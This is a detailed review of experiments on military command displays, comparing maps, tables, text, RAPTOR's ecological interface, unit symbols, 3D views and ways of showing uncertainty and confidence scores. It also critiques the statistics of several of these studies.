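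Two details of the experiment reduce the contrast further. The officers with tables apparently also had maps on the wall, so the experiment compared graphics and a map with tables and a map. The officers also ignored some of the slides on which a graphic might have helped most, and a slide's format can't affect the plan of an officer who doesn't open it. Only one officer in each group opened the slide with the locations of enemy units, and nine in each group opened the one for friendly units.

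Nawrocki still thought that some information, such as lists of numbers, was inherently suited to tables and some, such as movement, to graphics. He thought researchers should first establish what commanders need to know. Seventeen of the 28 officers complained that information on how the units were organised was spread over too many slides, a problem that affected both forms. Some lost track of where they were when they switched between the map of the whole area and enlarged maps of parts of it. Nawrocki suggested split screens or blinking lights to help them.

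### A search game with a map or a written report

Maps showed their clearest advantage in a game called Shadow Force. For *The Impact of Information Displays on Decision Making* (Shevlin, Jackson and colleagues, 2017), the US Army Research Laboratory recruited about 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play the game in pairs. Each pair had five rounds to find four missile launchers hidden in a five-by-five grid, using satellites, drones, spies and special forces, which varied in reliability. Both partners received all the findings.

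Half the players saw the findings on the grid, where "0" meant no target, "?" meant a possible target and "!" meant a confirmed one. The other half read them in a situation report sorted by day, in lines such as "Possible target at D4". At the end, each player marked the four squares where the launchers seemed to be.

Players with the map found an average of 2.35 of the 4 launchers, and players with the text found 1.48. Someone who marked four squares at random would find 0.64 on average, because each guess has a 4 in 25 chance of being right. The map players beat that baseline by about twice as much as the text players did. They were also faster, averaging 162 seconds against 258 for the text players.

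Shevlin and colleagues state that each group had 50 players, but they report 198 degrees of freedom, which implies 100 scores per group. Their test result also fits 100 per group. Recalculated with 50, the difference is smaller but still highly significant. Partners shared their information, so their scores were probably similar, and a strict analysis might count each pair only once. The map's advantage would remain significant even with 25 pairs per group.

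The report also claims a significant difference in confidence, which players with the text rated at 2.44 on average and players with the map at 2.26. But the test statistic is 1.23, and it would have to be nearly 2 for the difference to be significant. The report offers overconfidence as one possible reason players with the text scored lower, but these ratings are not good evidence that the text made them overconfident.

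Its other explanation is more convincing. A text player who read "Possible target at D4" on the first day and "No target at D4" on the third had to find and combine both lines, and do the same for each of 25 squares. The map showed both findings in square D4. Players also marked their answers on the same grid, so the map group saw the clues in the layout they used to answer. These conditions are close to the best possible for a map, and the players were members of the public in a short game. A map may help less when an officer has to judge why the enemy put launchers in those squares.

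### Patrol reports with pictures beside the text

Most military reports are long documents with any photographs attached at the end. MacKillop (2014), in *The Effects of Text, Graphic, and Imagery Placement on Understanding and Retention*, compared this standard format with one that blended text, maps and pictures. MacKillop, a Canadian captain who had commanded a reconnaissance platoon in Kandahar, wrote reports on two invented patrols in both formats. The standard version described the route in a table of grid references, bearings and distances. The blended version showed the route on a map, with each photograph next to the place and paragraph it belonged to.

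The 57 participants were experienced Canadian officers and senior non-commissioned officers. Each read about one patrol in the standard format and the other in the blended format, with 20 minutes for reading and 15 for a closed-book test. One group started with the standard format and the other with the blended format, so neither practice nor fatigue could explain a difference between the formats. The average score was 48.6 per cent with the standard format and 58.1 per cent with the blended one. Both groups did better with the blended format, by 9 and 10 percentage points.

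The scores for each part of the test are more informative than the total score. In one part, participants had to answer simple factual questions. In another, they had to locate events on a map, recognise a photograph and sketch the patrol's route. In a third, they had to write short assessments.

| Type of question | Patrol 1, standard | Patrol 1, blended | Patrol 2, standard | Patrol 2, blended |
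|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 67% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Places and images | 36% | 52% | 47% | 63% |
| Written assessments | 50% | 57% | 47% | 59% |

The blended format added 16 points on questions about places and images for both patrols. On simple facts, it added nothing for one patrol and 4 points for the other. The overall gain of nearly 10 points therefore depends partly on the test's design, since 45 of the 105 marks were for places and images. A test of simple facts alone would have shown almost no benefit. The improvement in the written assessments is perhaps the most valuable to a commander, because those questions were about what the patrol's findings meant.

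The experiment can't separate the effect of graphics from that of layout, because the standard report contained the same photographs and the blended version also changed the order, the colours and the amount of white space. MacKillop designed both formats and the tests, although a panel of other soldiers marked the written answers. The participants strongly preferred the blended format, rating it 8.3 out of 10 against 5.4 for the standard one, and gave the highest marks to the direction arrows and the drawn route. A serious drawback is that the second blended report took about eight hours to put together, which is longer than any patrol commander in the field has.

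### Reading under time pressure

Time also affects which form works best. *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* (Coury and Boulette, 1992), a study funded by the US Army, trained 20 people to recognise which of four states a system was in from the values of four variables. Ten saw the values as digits, and the other ten saw them as a single polygon whose shape changed with them. Command interfaces such as RAPTOR, described in the next section, also combine several values into one graphic. The participants were not told the rules and learned from 384 examples with feedback. Only those who reached 90 per cent accuracy went on to the second day.

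On the second day, Coury and Boulette gave participants time limits of 100, 50 and 25 per cent of the time each had needed to answer without pressure.

| Accuracy | No limit | 100% of own time | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98% | 90% | 88% | 58% |
| Polygon | 93% | 81% | 80% | 73% |

The digits gave better results than the polygon until the time became very short, when accuracy with the digits fell sharply. People have to read digits one after another, and below some minimum time they cannot read all four, whereas they can take in the polygon as a whole.

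These percentages understate the polygon's advantage in speed, because the time limits were relative to people's usual time with each display. Without pressure, people needed 3.7 seconds with the digits and 1.8 with the polygon, so half the usual time with digits was about as long as the full time with the polygon. With about 1.8 seconds for either display, accuracy was 88 per cent for digits and 81 per cent for the polygon. With about 0.9 seconds, it was 58 per cent for digits and 80 per cent for the polygon. Digits become the more accurate display somewhere between one and two seconds, at least for four two-digit numbers.

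Accuracy with the polygon also depended on how clearly the values fell within one state. People made most of their wrong choices with it when the values lay near the border between two states, where the shapes looked alike and a small change in one value could change the right answer. Accuracy with digits was about the same for clear and borderline cases, except under the tightest time limit. This is a problem for design because emergencies tend to be both rushed and ambiguous. Coury and Boulette recommended showing both forms. Most command decisions allow minutes, so the results apply more directly to an air defence operator than to a battalion commander planning a crossing, though a commander may also look at a display for only a second between radio calls.

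### How far cognitive fit explains the results

If cognitive fit theory is right, people should do better with maps when they have to work out where something is or how things are positioned relative to each other. They should do as well or better with text and tables when they need a particular fact or value.

| Experiment | What people had to find out | Form expected to help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
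| Vicino and Ringel | Which of three sectors faces an attack | Map | No difference |
| Nawrocki, 1972 | Which units to move between three groups | Table, if either | No difference in accuracy or time |
| Nawrocki, 1973 | How to organise a division's defence | Differs from step to step | Too imprecise to tell |
| Shevlin and colleagues | Which squares contain launchers | Map | Map much better |
| MacKillop, places and images | Where events happened and what things looked like | Map and pictures | 16 points better |
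| MacKillop, simple facts | Individual facts | Text, or neither | 0 and 4 points better with the blended format |
| Coury and Boulette, clear cases | The overall pattern of four values | Polygon | Polygon better when time was very short |
| Coury and Boulette, borderline cases | Small differences in one value | Digits | Digits better when time was moderate |

MacKillop's results are the best evidence that a format helps when it fits the question. The same people read the same reports, and the blended format helped a lot with one type of question but hardly at all with questions about facts. If people had simply liked the new format more or put more effort into reading it, their scores on facts would probably have risen too. Shadow Force is consistent with this pattern but is a weaker test, because its questions were only about places and so can't show that the map's advantage would disappear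 for other questions.

For now, Vicino and Ringel's experiment and Green's repetition of it are the main evidence against a simple version of the theory that maps help with spatial tasks. Judging an attack from the position of enemy units seems to be a spatial task, yet the map did not help, even with only 20 seconds per slide. Perhaps the tables sorted the units well enough for people to see which of the three forces was growing without picturing the ground. Choosing among three sectors is also a coarse measure, which may hide differences in understanding. Both explanations are guesses made after the fact.

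After-the-fact reasoning is a general weakness of cognitive fit, because anyone who knows the result can usually describe the task as spatial or symbolic to match it. In *Human Cognition and Information Display in C3I System Tasks*, a review for the US Army, Howell, Lane and Holden (1988) found it well established that the advantage of one form over another depends heavily on what people have to do with the information. But they considered the classification of mental tasks still primitive and saw no reliable way to predict what someone would need in a given situation. Real command tasks also mix spatial and symbolic work. The officers in the 1973 experiment needed distances for one step and unit strengths for the next, so graphics might have helped with some steps and hindered others, with little net effect on the final score.

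A stronger test would sort the questions into types beforehand, give each type to both people with maps and people with tables, and include enough officers to detect a modest difference. Until then, matching the format to the type of question is a sensible working rule. The evidence for using maps to answer "where" questions is stronger than the evidence that tables beat maps on facts, since MacKillop's readers did no worse on facts with the blended format.

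### Sentences written by AI assistants

Large language models produce text, so an assistant built on one will tend to brief the commander in sentences unless its designers connect it to the map. If those sentences list positions, the commander has to assemble a picture of the map from separate lines, as the text players in Shadow Force had to do with the grid.

But an assistant can also draw conclusions for the commander. If the commander at the river asks which company is nearest the ford, the assistant can reply that C Company is, at 3.2 kilometres. That answer is quicker to use than any map, because with a map the commander would still have to compare the distances. Shadow Force did not test this kind of text. Its situation report contained raw findings, and the players had to draw the conclusions.

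A one-sentence answer from the assistant covers only one question. On a map, an officer who has found C Company can also see that B is close to the bridge, where the tanks are, and that A could reach the ford without passing either. An officer given only the sentence has to think of asking about each of these. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a sentence. If the software has confused two grid references and names A Company instead, the sentence looks just as plausible, but a map with the right positions would make the error obvious.

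AI could also remove the main obstacle to MacKillop's format. Most of the eight hours went into arranging existing material, such as the route, the photographs and the patrol commander's notes. Software that has the time and place of each photograph can automatically put the photograph beside the right paragraph and draw the route, and MacKillop proposed an automated version. For the question about the ford, a similar display would put the sentence next to the map, highlight C Company and the ford, draw the 3.2-kilometre line between them, and print "fuel 40%" beside the company's symbol. The commander then has the answer, can check it at a glance, and may notice that the nearest company also has the least fuel.

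## Displays built around the commander's decisions

To choose between the bridge and the ford, the commander at the river needs to know whether the trucks can cross before the water gets too deep. A map can show where the trucks are and a table can list the water level, but the commander still has to work out how much time is left. Ecological interface design is a method for finding relations like the one between the trucks' progress and the water level, and drawing them so that people can see the answer instead of calculating it. RAPTOR, a prototype display for US Army battalion commanders, applies the method to a whole battle. In its main test, officers with RAPTOR reported on the battle much faster and more accurately than officers with text reports, but they did not choose a course of action significantly faster.

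### From the mission down to the fuel tanks

The engineers Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente described ecological interface design in 1989. The method started in industrial process control, and designers later applied it to military command and computer network defence (Bennett, 2014, *Ecological interface design*). "Ecological" refers to the surroundings in which people work and act. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025), a paper on statistical software, describes the central idea as making the constraints and relationships of a field of work visible to the people in it.

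Designers therefore analyse the work before they draw anything. They describe it at five levels, from its purpose down to physical objects. The table applies these levels to the river crossing and lists the corresponding parts of RAPTOR.

| Level | At the river | In RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Take the road junction | Tasks and purposes written on the timeline |
| Priorities and limited means | Combat power to spend, hours before the ford closes | Overall colour of each unit, force ratio |
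| Activities | Distract the enemy, move, cross | Timeline, symbol for each unit's role |
| What the equipment can do | Trucks wade through up to one metre | Resource bars, weapon ranges |
| Physical things and places | Positions, depth of water, banks | Map |

Reading down the table shows how a purpose is achieved, and reading up shows why each item matters. If the water rises faster than expected, the trucks can no longer wade, the crossing fails, and the battalion does not reach the junction by that route. A commander who sees this chain can go back up to the purpose and look for another way to achieve it, such as the bridge. Hall, a US Army major, argues in the master's thesis *Raptor* (2009) that this helps people deal with events nobody planned for.

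The analysis also shows which relations are worth drawing. At the river, the ford closes to the trucks at six. If they need half an hour to cross, they must start by half past five. A timeline can show all of this at once:

```
              0400    0430    0500    0530    0600    0630
Ford usable   ================================
Diversion             ########################
Trucks cross                          ########
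```

If the trucks fall twenty minutes behind, their bar moves right and extends past the end of the ford's bar. The commander can see without arithmetic that the plan no longer works.

Designers also divide information into wholes and parts. In RAPTOR, a battalion, its four companies and its twelve platoons each have five resources, which makes 85 values. That is too many to follow during a battle, so the display summarises them and lets the commander open the details. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) recommends the same approach for control rooms, and suggests reducing a long chain of conditions to a single "met" or "unmet", with a way to see each condition.

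### The parts of RAPTOR

RAPTOR (Representation Aiding Portrayal of Tactical Operations Resources) shows all its main displays on a single screen, so the commander does not have to open and close windows. The psychologist Kevin Bennett, Lawrence Shattuck and two others applied for a patent on it in 2007.

The map shows friendly and enemy units over contour lines, along with the points where units must coordinate. Each friendly symbol changes colour with the state of the unit's resources. Clicking on a company replaces its symbol with those of its three platoons and leaves the other companies unchanged.

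The timeline below the map, which Army staffs call a synchronisation matrix, has a row for each unit, text for each task, and a vertical line marking the present time. The commander can drag a slider back to replay the battle, or forward to preview the plan. Dragging a coordination point changes the plan, and the affected units see the change on their own screens.

Officers may find such a timeline hard to read if they did not write it. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes tests of CADET, software that works out the details of a course of action and presents them as a synchronisation matrix. Officers had some difficulty understanding the matrix, although its format was conventional, possibly because a matrix works as shorthand for one's own reasoning but is much less effective for presenting someone else's. This matters for AI assistants that draft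 plans, because the commander did not take part in the reasoning behind those plans.

The friendly resource display has a bar each for tanks, armoured troop carriers, ammunition, fuel and personnel. Green means 85 to 100 per cent, amber 70 to 84, red 50 to 69, and black anything lower. With the fuel levels of the three companies at the river, and assuming equal tanks, the fuel bars would look like this:

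```
A Company   ################      80%   amber
B Company   #############         65%   red
C Company   ########              40%   black
Battalion   ############          62%   red     A  C
```

The letters at the end show which companies differ from the battalion's average. *Graphical User Interface Using Perception-Action Icons and a Method Thereof* (2007), the patent application by Bennett, Shattuck and colleagues, puts a company's letter on the battalion's bar whenever the company's colour differs from the battalion's. An amber A and a black C would warn the commander that company A is in better shape than the average suggests and company C is in much worse shape. The unit as a whole takes the colour of its scarcest resource, so a unit with plenty of ammunition but no fuel takes the colour of its fuel supply.

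Bennett and colleagues also changed the units of measurement to suit the decision. Army reports gave fuel in gallons, but a commander needs to know how far the unit can go. By their figures, a tank travels roughly 277 kilometres on 300 gallons, and a troop carrier travels about as far on 100. Their display therefore shows fuel as the distance the shortest-range vehicle can cover. It shows ammunition as the number of armoured vehicles the unit could destroy.

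They considered combining the five resources into one pentagon, similar to the polygon that Coury and Boulette tested. They decided against it because the resources vary largely independently, so a lopsided pentagon would draw attention without meaning anything in particular.

The enemy display counts vehicles as known, suspected or disabled. When scouts confirm a suspected tank, it moves to the known count. The force ratio display compares the two sides' combat power, with a line for the actual ratio and a paler one for the ratio the plan expected. US Army doctrine calls for a ratio of at least three to one when attacking a defended position, so a commander might stop an attack if the actual line falls well below the planned one.

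A force ratio displayed this clearly can hide weak assumptions. In one of Hall's scenarios the enemy were insurgents without armoured vehicles, so the software counted each car bomb as a tank and each ambush team as an infantry fighting vehicle. This kept the display working, but a commander could not have relied on the resulting ratio for any decision. The officers who used RAPTOR gave the force ratio display 4 out of 5, the lowest rating for any part of the system, and several thought it took up too much space.

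### Adding up fuel from separate reports

RAPTOR was meant to improve on an Army interface called Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below. Hall built an experimental version of that interface as the baseline for comparison. To find the battalion's fuel level in RAPTOR, an officer looks at the battalion's fuel bar. In the baseline, the officer clicks a button for reports, chooses the tab for routine messages, opens the report from A Company, finds the fuel line, and writes down or remembers the number. The officer then does the same for the other companies and adds up the results, while the report windows cover much of the map.

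In an early experiment on this difference, Bennett and colleagues had six captains and six sergeants first class answer 324 questions each, half with RAPTOR and half with a version of the Army interface. The questions asked for a number, a colour code, or the unit that needed a particular resource. RAPTOR was significantly better on five of the six comparisons, which covered speed and accuracy for each of the three types of question. The participants only looked up information, with no battle going on and no decision to make.

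### Hall's experiment

Hall then tested both interfaces in simulated battles with 16 Army officers. Nearly all were majors, and 15 had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. Eight used RAPTOR and eight used the baseline. Each officer trained on the assigned interface until they answered every question on a test correctly, then commanded a battalion in two 25-minute scenarios, an attack in the desert and a raid on insurgents in a town.

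Three times in each scenario, the simulation stopped and the officer had to prepare a situation report with 22 items about past events, current strength and the next actions. While the battle was running, the officers also had to answer four of the commander's critical information requirements and choose one of three courses of action. Hall, Shattuck and Bennett (2012) published the work as *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control*. The thesis gives these averages:

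| Measure | RAPTOR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Report items correct, out of 22 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Time to complete a report | 198 seconds | 363 seconds |
| Critical questions correct, out of 4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Time to answer a critical question | 38 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Looks at the written order, per scenario | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| Time to choose a course of action | 81 seconds | 94 seconds |

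All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Each group had only eight officers, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those in the report scores. A bigger concern is exactly what the experiment compared.

The baseline had no timeline, no force ratio and no preview of alternative plans. Its users had the same information in a printed order, which they had to leaf through while watching the screen. The advantage may therefore come from having everything in one place rather than from the five-level analysis. Several baseline users drew their own tables on notepaper to keep track of the reports. A plain table that automatically totaled every company's resources might have provided much of the same advantage, but Hall did not test one.

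Some of the questions also suited RAPTOR. In the attack scenario, two of the four critical questions asked for the force ratio and the colour codes of the mortar platoon, both of which RAPTOR displays. These questions were fair, since commanders do ask for such things, but they test whether officers can find information the designers expected them to need. They give little idea of how well RAPTOR would help with questions its designers had not anticipated.

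Officers had five minutes to collect the information for each report, and baseline users probably ran out of time, so their low score may reflect unfinished reports more than wrong answers. But the pauses also helped baseline users by keeping the enemy still while they worked. In a real battle, the enemy would have kept moving during each six-minute pause, and a report compiled that slowly would be partly out of date by the time it was finished.

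The officers could also consult their screens during the pauses, so their scores measure how well they could find and combine information, and only indirectly how much they knew about the situation without looking.

Baseline users considerably overestimated the accuracy of their reports compared with the scores, while RAPTOR users slightly underestimated theirs. Such overconfidence could be a serious danger of piecemeal reports, since officers won't look for information they don't know they have missed. But if the baseline users rated only the items they had completed, part of their overconfidence comes from the scoring.

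The scoring of missed workload prompts probably exaggerates the gap between the groups without explaining all of it. A prompt appeared every five minutes, and anyone who did not respond within 30 seconds received a score of 7, on the assumption that they were too busy. This rule could inflate the baseline group's average, but if both groups had felt the same workload, baseline users would have had to miss more than half of their prompts to produce the difference.

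To keep the battles comparable, Hall switched off several of RAPTOR's controls, including those for moving coordination points and previewing the plan. The results therefore show more about how well people can read RAPTOR than about how well they can command with it. Shattuck supervised the thesis and Bennett supplied the design, so a test by people with no stake in RAPTOR would be valuable.

### Better awareness without a faster choice

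RAPTOR users knew much more but didn't choose sooner, most likely because the choice did not depend on the extra knowledge. In the attack, the right course of action depended on which company first broke through the enemy's obstacles. In the raid, it depended on where an insurgent leader was. Both groups had a map and a printed list of rules linking each event to a plan, so an officer could notice the event, look up the rule and choose correctly without knowing how much fuel any unit had.

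Every officer chose the correct plan, so the experiment could not show an improvement in the quality of decisions either. Because the times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 63 seconds among RAPTOR users, and each group had only eight officers, the experiment would probably have missed a true speed advantage of half a minute.

Baseline users chose faster than RAPTOR users in the raid. Hall suggests that they recognised the situation from Iraq or Afghanistan and decided early. But at least seven of the eight RAPTOR users had served there too, so such experience does not explain why the groups differed. With so few officers, the difference may be chance.

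The experiment is good evidence that RAPTOR helps officers report on a battle, but it does not show whether RAPTOR helps them decide. A better test would make the right choice depend on several facts together. At the river, for example, the company closest to the ford might be short of fuel, while another has enough fuel but would arrive after six. Officers with a clearer picture should choose better in such a test. If they did not, commanders would have less reason to want that picture.

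The method has spread even though that evidence is still missing. In *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems*, Kilgore and Voshell (2014) applied it to supervising teams of unmanned vehicles. Fay proposed it for submarine control rooms, and Oryschak, a US Air Force captain, used it in a prototype for managing space missions.

### Military symbols

RAPTOR's map uses standard military symbols, which show a unit's side, type and size. In the system NATO countries share, a blue rectangle is a friendly ground unit and a red diamond is an enemy one. Two crossed lines inside the frame mean infantry, and an oval means armour. Marks above the frame give the size: three dots for a platoon, one upright line for a company, two for a battalion and an X for a brigade. The tank platoon at the bridge would be a red diamond containing an oval, with three dots on top.

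Conventional unit symbols date from when maps were marked in grease pencil, and they leave out most of what changes during a battle. Hawrylak and Miller (1985), in *Enhanced Tactical Symbology for Command and Control of Ground Forces*, point out that the symbols show a unit's identity, type and location but not its strength, ammunition or fuel. A company that has lost half its tanks therefore looks the same on the map as a fresh one.

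Units and system designers have filled the gap with their own inventions. Schmidt (1989) collected 210 works for *An Annotated Bibliography on Tactical Map Display Symbology* and noted that military systems used many ways of coding information, some of which conflicted. An officer moving between two such systems may misread a symbol that looks familiar.

Hawrylak and Miller, an Army captain and a Marine captain, designed a fuller set of symbols. Their friendly symbols have small bars showing the unit's condition and a red triangle where a resource is below 50 per cent. Enemy symbols contain the number of vehicles and show the unit's formation and direction. A question mark means the enemy unit is only suspected.

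They tested the set on 22 Army and Marine officers. Each officer fought one battle with the enhanced symbols and another with the conventional ones, and could read printed messages for anything the map did not show.

| Task | Enhanced | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about friendly units | 138 seconds | 241 seconds |
| Answer questions about the enemy | 222 seconds | 303 seconds |
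| Choose between courses of action | 159 seconds | 203 seconds |

First answers were about equally accurate with either set, so the officers were quicker to reach answers they could also have found by searching the messages longer. As in Hall's experiment, one group of facts was on the screen and the other was partly on paper. The results therefore support putting a unit's condition on the map, but they do not show that these bars and triangles are the best way to display it.

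The most interesting result is the time officers took to choose between courses of action, because Hall found no significant difference on a similar measure. Hawrylak and Miller calculated that a difference of 44 seconds would arise by chance about 6 times in 100, which was within their limit of 10. But their analysis treated each officer's two battles as if different people had fought them. It is better to compare each officer's two times, which their table of raw data makes possible. One officer has no result for his second battle because of a computer crash. Of the other 21, 16 chose faster with the enhanced symbols, and the average gain was 42 seconds. A gain that large would arise by chance about once in 80 experiments.

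The evidence for faster choices is thus stronger than the thesis claims, but it is only about speed, since the questions had no correct answers. An officer who sees everything on one map may decide sooner because the situation is clearer, or because the map makes it seem that nothing is left to check.

Extra detail also makes symbols harder to read. Ten of the 22 officers had trouble reading some of the information on friendly units, mostly where lines on the map crossed a symbol, though only four found the display too cluttered overall. RAPTOR avoids some of these problems by putting the bars beside the map and leaving only a colour on the symbol, but the commander then has to look back and forth between the map and the bars.

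### Three-dimensional maps

Computers can also tilt the map and draw the hills in perspective, which looks more like the real ground and helps people understand the shape of the terrain. Contour lines show the same heights, but the reader has to picture the hills, and not everyone does this well. If the commander wants to know whether the tanks at the bridge can see the ford, a view drawn from the tanks' position shows it directly.

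Tilted views distort distance. Suppose the software draws the three companies at the river from a viewpoint far to the south, looking down at 30 degrees. On the screen, a kilometre from north to south is then half as long as a kilometre from east to west.

| Company | True distance to the ford | Apparent distance in the tilted view |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 km | 4.1 km |
| B | 4.1 km | 2.2 km |
| C | 3.2 km | 3.0 km |

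C Company is nearest to the ford on the flat map, but B Company appears nearest in the tilted view. A commander who trusted the tilted view would send B Company, which would have to travel almost a kilometre further.

Height causes another error. From the same angle, a helicopter 300 metres above the ground appears at the same spot on the screen as a vehicle about 520 metres further north. A line from the helicopter down to the ground removes the ambiguity, but with thirty aircraft the lines clutter the screen. Hills also hide whatever is behind them, including any slope that faces away from the viewer and is steeper than 30 degrees. The display would not show an enemy platoon there, even though the platoon was in the database.

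The experimental evidence is consistent with the geometry. In experiments published in 2001, Mark St John, Harvey Smallman and colleagues compared flat and perspective views of simple blocks and natural terrain. People did better with perspective views when they had to understand a shape, and with flat views when they had to judge directions and distances between objects. The best display therefore depended on the task, as cognitive fit theory predicts.

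The flat map should therefore be the main display for most command decisions, because commanders constantly compare distances and positions. A perspective view is useful for answering a particular question about the ground. At the river, the commander could use one to check whether the far bank hides the ford from the tanks, then return to the flat map to decide which company to send.

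## Showing how certain the information is

A map symbol for a tank platoon looks the same whether a drone filmed the tanks a minute ago or a scout heard engines hours ago. Designers can show this uncertainty with words, numbers, faded symbols or regions on the map. In experiments, regions have helped people judge uncertain positions, though only under some conditions. Confidence scores from AI change which advice people accept, but they improve decisions less reliably.

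### Four doubts behind one symbol

A commander who trusts the platoon's symbol assumes that the platoon is where the symbol is, that it has tanks, that it has stayed there since the last report, and that the source was right. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian armed forces, lists eleven kinds of uncertainty. The four that correspond to these assumptions probably matter most for a single symbol.

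An object's position and its identity can be known with different degrees of certainty. The drone may place the vehicles to within 50 metres but leave open whether they are tanks, troop carriers or decoys. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that an image-recognition model can also be very confident about what an object is and still draw its outline in the wrong place.

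A reported position becomes less certain as the report ages. If tanks can drive 20 kilometres an hour across country, the platoon could cover the 5 kilometres from the bridge to the ford in 15 minutes. After half an hour, the area it could have reached is four times as large. According to press reports, outdated intelligence was partly to blame for the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section covers.

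Doubt about the source is the hardest of the four kinds to draw. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000) handled it with a text box beside the units. One box gave the parent unit as "suspected/determined (70)" and the location as "suspected (50)", followed by the sources (imagery and intercepted signals) and the time of the last update. The box covered all four kinds of doubt, but it took up a lot of space on the map, and nothing in it explained what the 70 and the 50 measured.

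### Ways of showing doubt, and what they cost

Chung and Wark divide methods of showing uncertainty into those that change the look of a symbol and those that add something to it. Changing the symbol takes no extra space but can make it harder to read, while additions leave the symbol clear but fill up the map.

| Method | For the tank platoon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "suspected" | Readers differ on how likely "suspected" is |
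| Number | "70%" | Needs a stated meaning |
| Faded or blurred symbol | Pale red diamond | Readers can tell only a few grades apart |
| Error region | Ellipse around the diamond | Regions of neighbouring units overlap |
| Time stamp | "0210" | The reader must work out the age |
| Text on pointing | Details appear under the cursor | Nobody reads what they don't point at |

Labels clutter the map more as the number of units grows. A label such as "70% 0210" is short, but sixty of them add 480 characters. Extra information can also make people perform worse when they are looking at a single object. Chung and Wark describe a target identification task in which people did worse with a graded symbol plus a written confidence level than with the symbol alone.

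A visual feature that shows uncertainty may also have another meaning on the same display. The Navy software described in an earlier section dimmed aircraft that posed little threat. If dimming also meant "poorly identified", an operator could not tell a harmless airliner from an unknown aircraft. Using red to show uncertainty would cause a similar problem, because red already marks enemy units.

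Doubt about time can go on a timeline. The forecast that the ford closes at six comes from one measurement and an assumed rise of 10 centimetres an hour. If the true rate is anywhere from 8 to 15 centimetres, the water will reach one metre at some point between five o'clock and a quarter to seven:

```
              0400    0430    0500    0530    0600    0630    0700
Ford usable   ================????????????????????????????
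Trucks cross                          ########
```

This version shows that trucks starting at half past five would make their whole crossing in the doubtful period, and that they would have to start by half past four to be safe. With a solid bar ending at six, the same trucks would appear to have just enough time.

### What "90 per cent" means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) explains this with weather forecasts. When a calibrated model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 80 per cent of those days. If it rains on only 70 per cent of the days with a 90 per cent forecast, the model is overconfident, as modern neural networks often are.

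Engineers measure how well confidence scores match results by grouping past predictions by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that came true. Suppose a detector gave 100 vehicles a score of 90 per cent and was right about 70, and gave another 100 a score of 60 per cent and was right about 60. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the average error is 10 points. In Nizri and colleagues' rain model, a standard correction reduced this error from 8.9 points to 0.8, while the model's accuracy stayed at just under 80 per cent.

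A calibrated score can still be useless. If 5 per cent of the objects in an area are hostile, software that marks every object "5% hostile" is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show the commander which ones to watch.

The share of hostile objects, or base rate, also affects how likely a detector's alarm is to be correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

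| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not hostile | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 objects, 50 of them hostile, and flags 140, including 45 of the hostile ones. It has caught 90 per cent of the hostile objects and classified 900 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so a seller could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate. But only 32 per cent of the flagged objects are hostile. An officer who reads "90%" beside a flagged symbol will probably take it as the chance that the object is hostile, and so overestimate that chance by a factor of nearly three.

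If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, the same detector would flag 450 of them and 50 of the others, so 90 per cent of its alarms would be right. A confidence score calibrated at the front, among many enemy vehicles, will therefore be too high in a town with few.

A second detector with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. On average it would also flag 40.5 of the 45 hostile objects and 9.5 of the 95 others, so 81 per cent of the objects flagged by both would be hostile. But if both detectors mistake the same burnt-out wrecks for hostile objects, the second alarm adds little information.

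A score beside a symbol needs a stated meaning. "Hostile 32%" is better than a bare "90%", which could refer to the object's identity, its position or the detector's record in a factory test. The display should also let the officer look up which objects and which area the figure is based on.

Even a well-labelled percentage can leave out why an assessment is uncertain. A score of 50 per cent might mean that two good sensors contradict each other, or that no sensor has collected enough data. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a cockpit display that separates belief, disbelief and ignorance, and shows what each sensor contributes. A pilot can then decide which sensor to rely on when they conflict, or go and look when ignorance is high. The paper reports no tests of the display with pilots.

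### Experiments on uncertain positions

A submarine crew that only listens can tell the direction of a sound but not how far away its source is, so it must work out the range from many bearings over time. Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), in *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, tested 16 submarine officers on four such problems. The display showed the uncertainty either in words or as an ellipse. Officers estimated the range better with the ellipse only when the ocean was noisy and the software had modelled the environment properly. The ellipse made no reliable difference to their confidence.

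The two conditions make sense, because there is less uncertainty to show in a quiet ocean, and the ellipse will be wrong if the software has wrong information about the ocean. But the advantage appeared in only one combination of conditions, and only 16 people took part, so the study needs repeating.

In a follow-up reported in *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014), 15 officers had to decide when they knew a target's position well enough to fire a torpedo. When the display showed uncertainty graphically, 80 per cent of their shots would have hit, compared with 62 per cent when it showed a table of possible solutions. Only the officers who did not teach submarine tactics benefited from the graphic display.

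The paper reports this difference as significant, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. Fifteen officers with two problems each should have taken 30 shots, but the paper counts 37 hits and misses. With either total, a gap between 80 and 62 per cent could easily be due to chance. The graphic version also contained somewhat more information than the table. The experiment therefore supports ellipses less strongly than the paper's summary suggests.

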